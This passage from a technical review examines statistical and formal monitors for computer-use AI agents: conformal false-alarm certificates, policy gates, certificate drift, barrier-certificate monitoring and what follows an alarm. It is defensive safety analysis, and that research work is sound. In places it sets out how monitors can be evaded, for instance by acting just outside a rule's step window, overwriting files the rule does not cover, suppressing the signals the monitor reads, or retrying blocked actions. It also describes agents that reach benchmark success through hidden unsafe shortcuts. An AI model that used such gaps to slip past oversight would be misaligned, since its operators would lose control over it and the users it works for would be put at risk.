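On MobileRisk, CORA caught 33 more unsafe cases than AutoGLM alone but also flagged 28 more safe ones, for a false-alarm rate of 54%. Its F1 score of 66% is not directly comparable with the 19% for a language-model critic, because F1 depends heavily on the share of unsafe cases in the test. Half of CORA's cases were unsafe, whereas the percentages imply that only seven of the critic's 130 were.

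On Phone-Harm's harmless tasks, CORA called the Diagnostician on 0.42% of steps, which is the best evidence that it can avoid interrupting safe work. CORA also added less than a second to an average step of about 20 seconds.

### Simulating the violations

Flight testing also has few unsafe examples, because collecting them in the air is dangerous. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator instead. Its monitor warns a test pilot to abandon a manoeuvre before the aircraft becomes unsafe.

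The researchers drew the aircraft's uncertain parameters at random from a plausible range and simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot applies the rudder for one second each way. A flight counted as unsafe if sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. They repeated this until they had 50 unsafe flights, along with a larger number of safe ones.

The monitor uses the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. It then calculates

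s = (distance to nearest unsafe example)² − (distance to nearest safe example)²

A low score means that the predicted state looks more like the unsafe examples. To set the threshold, the researchers score each of the 50 unsafe flights against the other examples and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

k = ⌈51 × (1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 10% miss budget, k is 46, so four of the 50 unsafe flights score above the threshold. By the same ranking argument as for false alarms, a new unsafe flight has a 5/51 chance, or 9.8%, of escaping a timely warning. The lowest miss rate that 50 unsafe flights can certify is 1/51, or about 2%.

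Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from ten different sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested it on 500 simulated flights. The average miss rate stayed within the budget.

The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft's parameters are another random draw from the simulator's range, and that the simulator correctly predicts how such an aircraft flies. The test can't check either assumption because it used the same simulator. The bound is also an average over possible aircraft. The model is deterministic for a particular aircraft flying this exact manoeuvre, so the monitor would warn in time on either every flight or none.

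A virtual machine could serve as the simulator for desktop agents, where researchers can let an agent delete photographs as often as they like. Getting the mix of accidents right is much harder. Flight engineers have equations of motion and data from earlier flights, but nobody has a comparable model of agents' mistakes.

Suppose 90% of the simulated accidents are deletions, which the monitor always catches, and 10% are emails to the wrong address, which it always misses. The simulated miss rate is then 10%. But if misaddressed emails make up half of real accidents, the real miss rate is 50%.

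### Enforcing a written policy

Some rules don't need a statistical bound because software can enforce them exactly. Take a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient. A gate, meaning a monitor that can block actions before they happen, keeps a total for each recipient and blocks a transfer if

amount already sent today + new amount > limit

This needs no calibration runs, and it holds however strangely the agent behaves, as long as every transfer passes through the gate.

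Ray proves which policies a gate can enforce without blocking anything they permit. To enforce a policy this way, the gate must be able to recognise, from the actions so far, the exact action that would break it. "Every payment must eventually have a confirmation" does not qualify because a missing confirmation might still arrive, so the violation never becomes certain, and the gate can't reverse the payment.

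The gate also needs correct facts. Ray's example is a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. The gate can check the recipient against a list, but only a fallible judge can decide whether the text contains personal information, so this part of the rule again needs a statistical bound. With a screen agent, the gate must also work out that a click at certain coordinates will send money to a particular account.

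Even perfect enforcement stops only the actions the policy forbids. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (2026) describes monitors that check for a trigger followed by a forbidden action within a fixed number of steps. If the rule forbids uploads within five steps of opening a password file, an agent that uploads the file on the sixth step does not break it. Tether's perfect recall similarly excluded attacks that broke no data-flow rule. A policy against deleting the user's photographs would not stop an agent from overwriting each one with a blank image, unless the policy also covered overwriting.

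Formal rules can also raise false alarms when they forbid harmless behaviour. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. More elaborate rules are harder to check. Ray proves that if a policy language is expressive enough, no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. Simpler rules, such as spending caps and revoked permissions, can still be checked.

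An operator can combine the two approaches by enforcing exact limits on payments and deletions and using a calibrated judge for harms that are hard to write as rules. Certifying the judge's miss rate would then require examples of unsafe actions that the limits let through, which would be even harder to collect.

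## When does a certificate stop holding?

A certificate covers future runs only if they resemble the calibration runs. The agent, its surroundings or the tasks people give it may change, and the labels on the calibration runs may be wrong. The calculation that produced the threshold reveals none of these problems, so an operator has to check for them separately.

### Changed agents and surroundings

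Kumar and colleagues applied CURA, without refitting it, to runs where Claude Opus 5 replaced qwen3.7-plus as the planner. AUROC fell from 0.828 to 0.717, and the false-alarm rate tripled. They don't give the new rate, but three times the 6.6% measured at the 10% budget would be about 20%.

The new planner may not be the only cause of the 20% false-alarm rate. The only runs Kumar and colleagues describe that Claude planned from the start are 69 repeats of tasks the original agent had failed. Of these, 23 succeeded. If they used these runs for the test, all the successes came from unusually hard tasks, where even a good run may be long and full of setbacks. The 20% rate would also represent only four or five false alarms.

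A better agent can raise the false-alarm rate even if it handles the old tasks as before, because it also succeeds at harder ones. If newly solved tasks make up 10% of its successes and trigger false alarms 40% of the time, the overall rate rises from 6.6% to about 10%. New kinds of failure may lower recall, but they can't break the bound, because it covers only successful runs.

*ConformalGuard* (2026), which describes a gate for language-model classifiers, puts a limit on the damage. If ε is the total variation distance between the calibration cases and the new ones (the largest difference in the probability of any event), then

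false-alarm rate ≤ α + ε

because an alarm is one such event. A rise from 6.6% to 20% therefore implies an ε of at least 13 percentage points. But an operator rarely knows ε in advance.

A monitor's accuracy can depend as much on the agent's surroundings as on the agent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests a monitor that measures how far the text of a customer-service run differs from the text of successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when an open model did. An AUROC of 0.547 means the monitor ranked runs little better than chance, which no choice of threshold can fix. A monitor based on the agent's internal activations performed similarly with both customers, at 0.781 and 0.810.

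A certificate can also stop holding when the time between an agent's actions changes. According to *Bistable by Construction* (2026), this time ranges from seconds in a fast loop to minutes when a person has to approve each action. If a slow connection raised the average score of CURA's normal steps from 0 to 1, the CUSUM total would climb by 0.5 per step and cross the threshold of 16.97 at step 34, whether or not the agent was in trouble.

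A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its certificate still holds. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* tested sets of predicted labels that should have contained the right label 90% of the time. In all 12 tests on data from a different source, the sets contained it in none of 2,000 cases. Two of the models still ranked the right label first 77–78% of the time, but with less confidence than the old threshold required for including a label in the set.

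A shift can also make a system too cautious. In *Green SARC* (2026), which limits the computing costs of AI agents, a bound calibrated on short conversations should have held 90% of the time. On long ones it held 98.8% of the time, so the system rejected work needlessly.

A certificate is more likely to hold under new conditions if the monitor's original error rate was well below its budget. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested alarms for robots on tasks absent from the calibration data. Learn-then-Test kept to its targets in far more cases than two other conformal methods, perhaps partly because its thresholds are strict. CURA's average false-alarm rate of 5.6%, for example, could rise by four points without exceeding a 10% budget. But such a margin can run out quickly, as it did for Gao's monitors, which exceeded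 their budget on new cases from the same benchmark.

### Recalibrating

The usual remedy is to collect successful runs from the changed agent and use them to choose a new threshold. *ConformalGuard* lists the steps to follow after any update to the monitor: freezing the new version, collecting fresh legitimate cases, scoring them, recomputing the threshold, and only then deploying.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) measured the effect of getting this order wrong by replacing one model in a document-retrieval system with a weaker one. The miss rate stayed at 8.9% when the researchers calibrated the threshold on the new model, but rose to 15.4% when they kept a threshold based on the old one.

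The computing cost of recalibration would be small. In the CURA study, a successful run cost 8.5 cents on average and a failed one 31 cents. At a success rate of 80%, collecting 100 successes would take about 125 runs and cost about $16. An agent that succeeded as rarely as UI-TARS-1.5-7B would need about 320 runs. Finding out which runs succeeded is the larger expense. OSWorld has an automatic checker for each task, but a person may have to inspect every result when the agent does an operator's own work.

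A new threshold restores the false-alarm bound but doesn't improve how well CURA ranks failed runs above successful ones. With an AUROC of 0.717, CURA would probably catch fewer failures under the same bound than it did for the original agent. Refitting its models of normal behaviour might recover some of those detections, but that requires a second set of successful runs, separate from the one used for the threshold.

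An operator could instead keep adjusting the threshold, an approach called adaptive conformal inference. For a 10% false-alarm target, the operator raises the threshold by nine small units after each false alarm and lowers it by one unit after each successful run without an alarm. The changes balance when one successful run in ten triggers an alarm. In *Green SARC*, this method brought the bound back to 90.0%.

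This controls the rate only over the long term, and it requires knowing how each run would have ended. If every alarm stops the agent, the operator never learns which of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The operator would have to let some flagged runs continue, at least on tasks where a mistake does little harm.

### Averages across different tasks

Even if nothing changes, a certificate for all successful runs does not cover each kind of task separately. The table shows CURA's results by application at the single threshold for the 10% budget. The last column shows how many false alarms Learn-then-Test would permit if each application had its own certificate (δ = 0.05), calibrated on all of that application's successful runs.

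| Application | False alarms | Failures caught | False alarms permitted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several applications | 7 of 65 | 17 of 28 | 2 |
| Presentations | 3 of 40 | 2 of 7 | 0 |
| Spreadsheets | 3 of 37 | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| Browser | 1 of 37 | 2 of 9 | 0 |
| Code editor | 1 of 22 | 1 of 1 | No certificate possible |
| Operating system | 0 of 21 | 1 of 3 | No certificate possible |
| Image editor | 0 of 20 | 2 of 6 | No certificate possible |
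| Documents | 2 of 20 | 0 of 3 | No certificate possible |
| Media player | 1 of 15 | 0 of 2 | No certificate possible |
| Email | 1 of 13 | 2 of 2 | No certificate possible |
| **All** | **19 of 290 (6.6%)** | **30 of 71 (42%)** | |

The 10.8% false-alarm rate on tasks spanning several applications has a 95% interval from about 5% to 21%, so the true rate could easily be within the budget. The zero recall on documents and media-player tasks is based on only five failures, and a monitor that caught 42% of failures everywhere would miss all five about 6% of the time. The perfect recall on email is equally weak evidence because it is based on two failures.

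Separate guarantees need more data because each one has to pass its own test. Six of the ten applications have fewer than the 29 successes needed for a 10% budget. Tasks spanning several applications have enough, but they produced seven false alarms and only two would be permitted, so the threshold would have to rise and recall would probably fall. If the operator also wanted 95% confidence that all ten certificates held at once, the Bonferroni correction would set δ = 0.005 for each. Each would then need at least 51 successes, for a total of 510 split evenly among the ten.

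The average false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Tasks spanning several applications supplied 22% of the successful runs. If they supplied 80% of a user's successful runs, the expected false-alarm rate would be 9.7% instead of 6.6%, even with the same agent and monitor.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) recommends reweighting the calibration runs in such cases. Each run is weighted by how common its type is in deployment relative to calibration. Here, a run across several applications would count 3.6 times and any other run about a quarter. This corrects for the different mix if the operator knows the new mix and runs of each type still look the same as they did in calibration. But reweighting adds no evidence, and 80% of the weight would now rest on the 65 runs across several applications.

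An average can even hide the fact that a signal reverses direction between types of task. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, transcript length predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.640 across all tasks. The AUROC was 0.740 for airline tasks but 0.456 for retail tasks, where failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones.

### Unsafe runs labelled as successes

CURA's calibration relies on the benchmark's checker, so a run that finishes its task by an unsafe shortcut, which *OSGuard* calls an unsafe completion, can enter the calibration set as a success. In extreme cases, every success is of this kind. For example, *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) includes ordinary work tasks that an agent cannot fully complete without breaking a rule.

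The certificate stays valid for runs that pass the checker, but it then counts an alarm on an unsafe run as a false alarm. Let u be the share of these runs that are unsafe, r the alarm rate on them, and f the alarm rate on the safe ones. The certificate bounds the combination:

(1 − u)f + ur ≤ α

Therefore, r is at most α/u. If a quarter of the apparent successes are unsafe and the budget is 10%, a monitor that satisfies the certificate can flag at most 40% of the unsafe ones, however well it detects danger.

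If ten of 100 calibration runs are unsafe and the monitor correctly gives those ten the highest scores, Learn-then-Test permits four alarms, so the threshold must be higher than the scores of at least six unsafe runs. If the operator removes all ten from the calibration set, Learn-then-Test still permits four false alarms on the other 90. The threshold can then be low enough to catch all ten unsafe runs and some others like them.

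The bound on f, the false-alarm rate for truly safe runs, weakens less. In the worst case, f can reach α/(1 − u), where u is the fraction of runs that are unsafe. That is 13.3% in the example where a quarter are unsafe. If unsafe runs trigger alarms at least as often as safe ones, f stays within 10%.

How common such labels are depends on the checker. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas found that 27–78% of successes in a customer-service benchmark hid violations. They used GPT-5 as the judge and examined 131 cases by hand. With a 10% budget, a certified alarm could flag at most 37% of the runs with violations at the low end of that range, and at most 13% at the high end. But many of the violations were false or unsupported statements to the customer, which a monitor for unsafe actions might reasonably ignore.

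*NOMOS* (2026) gives a counterexample from the same family of benchmarks. The benchmark's checker compares the final database state with the correct one, so a forbidden cancellation counts as a failed task. A gate that blocked such actions improved success on airline tasks. On a desktop, an operator could reduce labelling errors by comparing files, messages and account settings before and after each calibration run.

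A checker can also make the opposite error and fail good runs that took an unusual route. Those runs drop out of the calibration set, but users will still see alarms on runs like them, which can weaken the false-alarm bound. Kumar and colleagues found one task that scored zero because the checker had crashed. Losing one run in 361 has little effect, but an overly strict checker could remove many more.

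### Harm with no behavioural trace

CURA had no way to detect the document-editing run in which the agent faithfully carried out a mistaken plan, because nothing in the agent's behaviour showed that the planned deletions were unnecessary. Recalibration can't help, because if a good run and a harmful one produce the same scores, any threshold flags both or neither. The false-alarm certificate still holds. Kumar and colleagues suggest a separate check that reads the plan before the agent acts on it and distinguishes edits backed by evidence from edits based only on the agent's beliefs. The document-editing run is a single case, so it shows that such harm can happen but not how often.

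An agent optimised against its monitor could also suppress the signals that CURA uses, and Kumar and colleagues claim no robustness to this.

### Monitoring the certificate itself

Two groups published ways to check a deployed certificate in October 2026. Both deal with systems such as robots and heating controllers, whose state researchers can describe with numbers. A supermartingale certificate assigns a value to each state and requires that value to fall, or at least not to rise, on average at each step. A barrier certificate applies this idea to safety. Its value B is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, so

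P(the system stays safe) ≥ 1 − B(x₀)

where x₀ is the starting state. If B starts at 0.1 and cannot rise on average, it can reach 1 in at most 10% of runs.

The proof behind a certificate usually relies on a model of the system or on training data, and the real system may behave differently. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that climbs towards a target in small steps and slips back on a quarter of them. The certificate is the distance to the target, which should shrink on average. A steeper slope might make the robot slip more often, and the distance could then stop shrinking on average.

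The monitor starts with one dollar and bets against the certificate. With a stake of one half, each slip multiplies its money by 1.375 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.875. The bet is fair if the robot slips a quarter of the time, because 0.25 × 1.375 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 1. The monitor raises an alarm if its money reaches $20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5% when the bet is fair. If the robot slips half the time, the money typically reaches $20 after about 32 steps.

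Small violations take much longer to detect. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened one controller by 5%, the certificate's condition failed at every step, but each version of their monitor detected the violation in fewer than half of 50 runs. When they weakened the controller by 20%, every version detected the violation in every run, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations. In a simulated system of tanks, violations that affected 5.5% of observations went undetected in all 50 runs.

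*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar bets to barrier certificates. An alarm means that the evidence no longer supports the certificate, but it doesn't predict danger. With noise added to one simulated system, 47% of runs triggered an alarm, but none left the safe region. A run can also head into danger without an alarm if B behaves as the certificate allows.

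They also tested a robot arm with deliberate faults. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. With alarms set to stop the arm, it left in 19. Some of those 19 did so within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. The researchers had lowered the early alarm threshold to raise alarms sooner, which weakened the false-alarm bound from 10% to about 27% per run.

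The bound applies to one run at a time. To limit the chance of any false alarm over 100 runs to 5%, an operator could allow each run 0.05%, but the bet would then have to reach $2,000 instead of $20.

Several things would have to change before these methods could work on a desktop agent. Someone would have to define a value that tracks how close a computer is to harm and that should not rise on average. The monitor would also have to observe the state that determines what happens next, but a screenshot doesn't show most files or background processes. Cao and colleagues leave such partly hidden systems to future work. Evidence would also have to accumulate across many runs, because the successful runs in the CURA study had a median of only 10 steps.

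An operator could apply the betting idea more directly to CURA's claim that at most 10% of successful runs trigger an alarm, although neither October study tests this. After each successful run, the operator doubles the money if there was an alarm and multiplies it by 8/9 if there was not. The bet is fair at a false-alarm rate of 10% and loses money on average below that. At 20%, roughly the rate that the new planner may have caused, the money would typically reach $20 after about 67 successful runs, by which time users would have seen about 13 false alarms.

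## What should happen after an alarm?

How much a monitor's errors matter depends on what happens after an alarm. The software around the agent can stop the run, withhold one action and let the agent continue, ask a person, or bring in a stronger model.

| Response | What a false alarm costs | What can go wrong after a correct alarm | Must the alarm come before the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | The whole task, which may be nearly finished | The agent leaves work half done | No, but stopping prevents only later harm |
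| Withhold one action | Usually one retry | The agent tries the same thing another way | Yes |
| Ask a person | Time, and perhaps attention to later alarms | The person approves the harmful action | Yes, if the person is to approve it |
| Bring in a stronger model | The model's fee, and possible disruption of a good run | The stronger model fails too | No, but enough steps must remain |

Of the monitors described earlier, DeAction and CORA can withhold an action, but CURA can't, because it scores each action only afterwards.

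### When is an interruption worthwhile?

Suppose a monitor estimates that an action is harmful with probability p. Let L be the loss that an intervention would prevent if the action is harmful, and C the cost of interrupting the agent if the action is safe. Intervening is worthwhile on average when

pL > (1 − p)C

The left side is the expected benefit and the right side the expected cost. Solving for p gives the threshold:

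p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a needless interruption wastes one minute of the user's time. If the agent moves some files to the wrong folder, the user needs two minutes to put them back, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%. If the agent deletes photographs that have no backup, the user might be willing to work 500 minutes to recover them, so the threshold would be 1/(1 + 500), or about 0.2%.

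A single threshold for both kinds of action either wastes time or leaves photographs unprotected. Suppose the agent proposes 950 reversible actions and 50 irreversible ones, with the costs above. The monitor correctly assigns a 5% risk to 50 of the reversible actions and five of the irreversible ones, and a 0.1% risk to the rest.

| Threshold | Actions interrupted | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 33% for every action | 0 | 154 minutes |
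| 0.2% for every action | 55 | 77 minutes |
| 33% if reversible, 0.2% if irreversible | 5 | 34 minutes |

No single threshold would do better than 77 minutes. The strict threshold protects the photographs, but 50 of its 55 interruptions are for actions the user could easily have undone.

The rule needs a probability, and a CUSUM total isn't one, but the monitor's precision can be used to apply the rule roughly. The monitor in the earlier base-rate example raised six false alarms for each correct one, so acting on its alarms is worthwhile on average only if the loss prevented is more than six times the loss from an interruption. A false-alarm certificate isn't enough to decide whether to act, because it limits only how often false alarms occur and doesn't cover the loss they cause.

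### Stopping the run

Kumar and colleagues calculated what would have happened if CURA had stopped each run at its first alarm. The thresholds come from the same runs and have no certified guarantee. The last column is calculated from the reported percentages.

| False-alarm setting | Output tokens saved | Tasks fully solved | Solved tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stopping | 0% | 80.3% | 0 |
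| 2% | 17.7% | 78.7% | 6 |
| 5% | 23.1% | 76.2% | 15 |
| 10% | 28.3% | 72.3% | 29 |
| 20% | 36.9% | 64.3% | 58 |

Most of the saving comes from the strictest setting, which stops the runs that are longest and least likely to succeed. Each further saving means losing more good work.

The 10% setting seems to save too little money to justify the solved tasks it loses. At the average costs that Kumar and colleagues report for solved and failed tasks, all 361 tasks cost about $47. If cost falls in line with output tokens, stopping saves about $13 and loses 29 solved tasks, or roughly 45 cents per lost task. A finished presentation is worth more than that to most users. At the 2% setting, stopping saves about $1.40 per lost task. These estimates leave out one benefit, which is that a stopped run doesn't end with a false claim of success.

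A fixed step limit might work as well as CURA. Ending every run at step 50 would have left 77.0% of tasks solved, slightly more than with CURA's 5% setting. But Kumar and colleagues do not report how many tokens that limit would save, so the two can't be compared directly.

Sadhuka and colleagues ran a similar test on the MATH dataset. With e-valuator stopping suspicious runs, the agent used 84% of the original 381,804 tokens and kept 86% of its accuracy, which fell from 57% to 49%.

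This is barely better than skipping questions at random. An operator who skipped a random 16% of the questions would also use about 84% of the tokens and keep 84% of the accuracy, which gives 48% instead of 49%. The competing methods did worse than random skipping, since they needed over 98% of the tokens for comparable accuracy. E-valuator's best reported result was more useful, keeping 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens on one dataset.

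CURA passes the same test easily. Skipping 28.3% of the desktop tasks at random would have left about 58% of them solved, well below CURA's 72.3%. This is partly because failed desktop runs are so long that stopping one saves a lot.

### Withholding one action

After an alarm, Claude Code's Auto Mode blocks the action and lets the agent continue. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the boundary. Anthropic argues that this makes false alarms tolerable, because each one leads to a single retry instead of ending the session. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the software brings in the user, or ends the process if nobody is there.

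Letting an agent retry after an alarm makes false alarms less disruptive, but it also gives the agent more chances to get a harmful action past the monitor. Auto Mode missed 17% of real overreach in Anthropic's test. At that rate, an agent that made three attempts at the same harmful goal would succeed at least once 43% of the time if the monitor's errors were independent, and probably less often if they tended to coincide.

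An interruption can also cause an agent that was doing well to fail. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without a critic, a small language model trained to predict failure. When the critic's estimated probability of failure passed 0.6, the software either undid the latest action and let the agent retry, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

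The researchers describe the result with three numbers. The baseline failure rate is p, the share of failures that intervention turns into successes is r, and the share of successes that it turns into failures is d. The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive when p > d / (r + d). This is the cost rule again, with tasks rescued in place of losses prevented and tasks ruined in place of interruption costs. One difference is that p here is the failure rate over all tasks, whereas the earlier p was the risk of one action.

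The critic ranked steps very well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but the interventions mostly did harm:

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success without critic | Success with critic (four versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| ALFWorld (household simulation) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
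| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On a third benchmark, GAIA, every version lowered the success rate of every agent. The only statistically significant gain, 2.8 percentage points, came on ALFWorld, where the agent already failed almost every task, so intervention had few successes to disrupt. In a pilot there, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention could help only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail, and about 89% did.

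Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's ability to absorb corrections matters more than the critic's accuracy, but this is only partly convincing. A critic can disrupt a successful run only by firing on it, so a high d also means that the critic often fired on runs that were going well. This can happen even when the critic has a good AUROC. Adjusting the critic's probabilities made it intervene 71% less often on GLM-4.7 but only 3% less often on MiniMax. Still, GLM-4.7 lost at most three points on HotpotQA even before that adjustment, so interruptions do seem to harm MiniMax's performance unusually badly.

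They recommend a pilot of 50 tasks, run with and without intervention, to estimate p, r and d before deployment. This would catch a collapse like MiniMax's. But if an agent solves 80% of its tasks, the pilot would contain only about ten failures. If intervention rescued three of them, r could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

None of these agents operated a desktop, where undoing an action is harder than in a simulator. Software can restore a deleted file from a snapshot, but it can't recall a sent email.

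### Bringing in a stronger model

Kumar and colleagues tested whether alarms could be used to decide when to pay for better help. They reran 70 of the 71 failed tasks in two ways, leaving out the document-editing case they had studied separately.

In the blanket version, Claude Opus 5 replaced the original planner from the start of every task. In the alarm-triggered version, the original agent tried again, and Opus 5 intervened only if CURA's total crossed the certified threshold for a 20% budget. Opus 5 then read the task, the plan, the recent steps and the current screenshot. It could add a short correction, or clear the executor's memory and force a new plan, at most twice per task.

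Each version solved 23 tasks, 17 of them the same. The alarm went off in 38 of the 70 reruns, so the second, alarm-triggered version called Opus 5 on about half as many tasks as the first. It also solved six tasks that the first had not, perhaps because it called Opus 5 when the agent was already stuck.

Some of these tasks would have succeeded on a second try without any help. An agent's behavior varies between runs, and the researchers had selected tasks it had just failed, so a rerun could only match or improve the result. Kumar and colleagues write that 13 of the changed outcomes in each version are consistent with this rerun variance. They therefore ask readers to focus on the tie between the versions, since luck should have helped both about equally.

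The tie doesn't show that the alarm went off at the right moments, because the experiment had no control that brought in Opus 5 on 38 randomly chosen runs, at similar steps and with the same powers. If such a control also solved 23 tasks, the alarm would have contributed nothing beyond a limit on spending.

Kumar and colleagues offer a partial substitute. If an operator had given the new planner to a random 38 of the 70 tasks, it would have solved 12.5 on average, well below the alarm-triggered version's 23. But the other 32 tasks get no second attempt in this estimate, whereas every task in the alarm-triggered version got one. If unaided reruns solve 13 of 70, rerunning those 32 tasks would add about six successes, for a total between 18 and 19. The remaining gap of four or five tasks is small, and it could also come from the different kind of help.

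In real use, an alarm also goes off on some runs that would have succeeded. At this threshold, CURA flagged 46 of the original 290 successes. The researchers reran those 46 under the alarm-triggered version, and 38 succeeded again. Two of the eight failures happened without any intervention, so those were due to chance. In some of the other reruns, the intervention seemed to protect the result, for instance with an instruction to stop revising finished work.

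With the 23 recoveries and eight losses, the system solved 305 of 361 tasks, or 84.5%, up from 80.3%. Its mean score rose from 82.9 to 86.8, and it called the stronger model on roughly a quarter of tasks.

This gain is probably overstated. Every failure except the one left out got a second attempt, whether or not CURA had flagged it the first time, but only the flagged successes were rerun, so the other 244 successes had no chance to turn into failures. If 13 of the recoveries and two of the losses were due to luck, the net gain would shrink from 15 tasks to about four. Rerunning all 361 tasks with the live alarm would remove this problem.

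### Asking a person

A person can approve a single action, take over a run or review the result. CURA's scores are fairly helpful for review. The fifth of finished runs with the riskiest scores contained 52% of the failures, so someone who checked those 72 runs would find a failure in about half of them. Approving actions during a run is more demanding, because the person has to keep examining each request even after many needless ones.

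Psychologists have studied the "cry wolf" effect of false alarms for decades. Designers of safety alarms usually set thresholds low to avoid missing anything, which makes most alarms false. According to the review of earlier work in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people who experience mostly false alarms trust the alarm less, respond more slowly and respond less often.

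*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) separates two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means carrying on as normal when it is silent. In the experiment, 88 people did a simulated flying task while a second system gave them warnings. That system was right either 90% or 60% of the time, and it was prone to false alarms for some participants and to misses for others.

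The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, while the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance. Trust explained part of the first effect, but the analysis favoured the view that it explained none of the second. Chancey's 2016 dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, reports the same design and number of participants, so it probably describes the same experiment and shouldn't count as a replication.

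If this carries over to agents, CURA's certificate helps with only one of the two problems. Few false alarms should keep users responsive to alarms. But at the 10% budget CURA misses more than half of failures, so users who notice will rightly keep checking the runs that raise no alarm.

Not every study finds that people respond less as false alarms become more common. In the driving experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings at both high and low reliability. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

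The closest evidence for agents comes from permission requests in coding tools. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of these requests, and its August 2026 figure is 97%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A high approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness, because if 99% of requests are safe, a perfectly attentive user should approve 99% of them.

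Anthropic measured attention more directly by planting dangerous commands among the requests that testers reviewed. It reports that testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This fits the idea that repetition reduces attention. But testers who reached 50 requests may have been working faster from the start, unless the researchers assigned the position of the dangerous command at random. The testers were also not protecting their own files, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users.

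Many users avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these cases, and in 31 the request had not made clear what the command would do, for example when a harmless-looking command runs a script that can contain anything. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they can't show how often review prevented it.

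In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 70.1% said they paid closer attention when the work was important or risky. One interviewee admitted that they often approved requests without much thought when in a rush.

None of these studies measured how people respond to alarms from a monitor on a screen agent, and their settings differ from a monitored desktop in important ways. Permission requests appear for a whole class of commands, most of them routine, so they resemble alarms from a monitor that flags nearly everything. A monitor that interrupts one run in twenty might keep people's attention much better. Participants in the flight experiment met many alarms in a short time, whereas a desktop user might see one a week and could read an explanation of it. It is reasonable to expect that more false alarms would also make desktop users respond less carefully, but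 the size of the effect could be very different.

Inattention changes the cost rule too. If a person stops only a fraction h of the harmful actions they are asked about, asking prevents an average loss of hL instead of L, and the threshold becomes

p > C / (C + hL)

For the permanent loss of the photographs, with L = 500 and C = 1, a perfectly attentive user should be asked whenever the risk exceeds 0.2%. The threshold rises to about 1.4% at the testers' overall refusal rate of 13.6%, and to nearly 4% at a refusal rate of 5%. Each needless question may also lower h for the next one, and C omits this effect if it counts only the minute lost.

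*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends assigning a form of oversight to each type of action, such as payments, deletions, password handling and messages to outsiders, with previews or confirmation for high-impact ones. It also recommends showing the user the plan before consequential work begins. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with plans more than with single commands, although many rejections may reflect users' preferences rather than danger. A plan also would not reveal every harmful step, because an agent could decide halfway through to delete the photographs.
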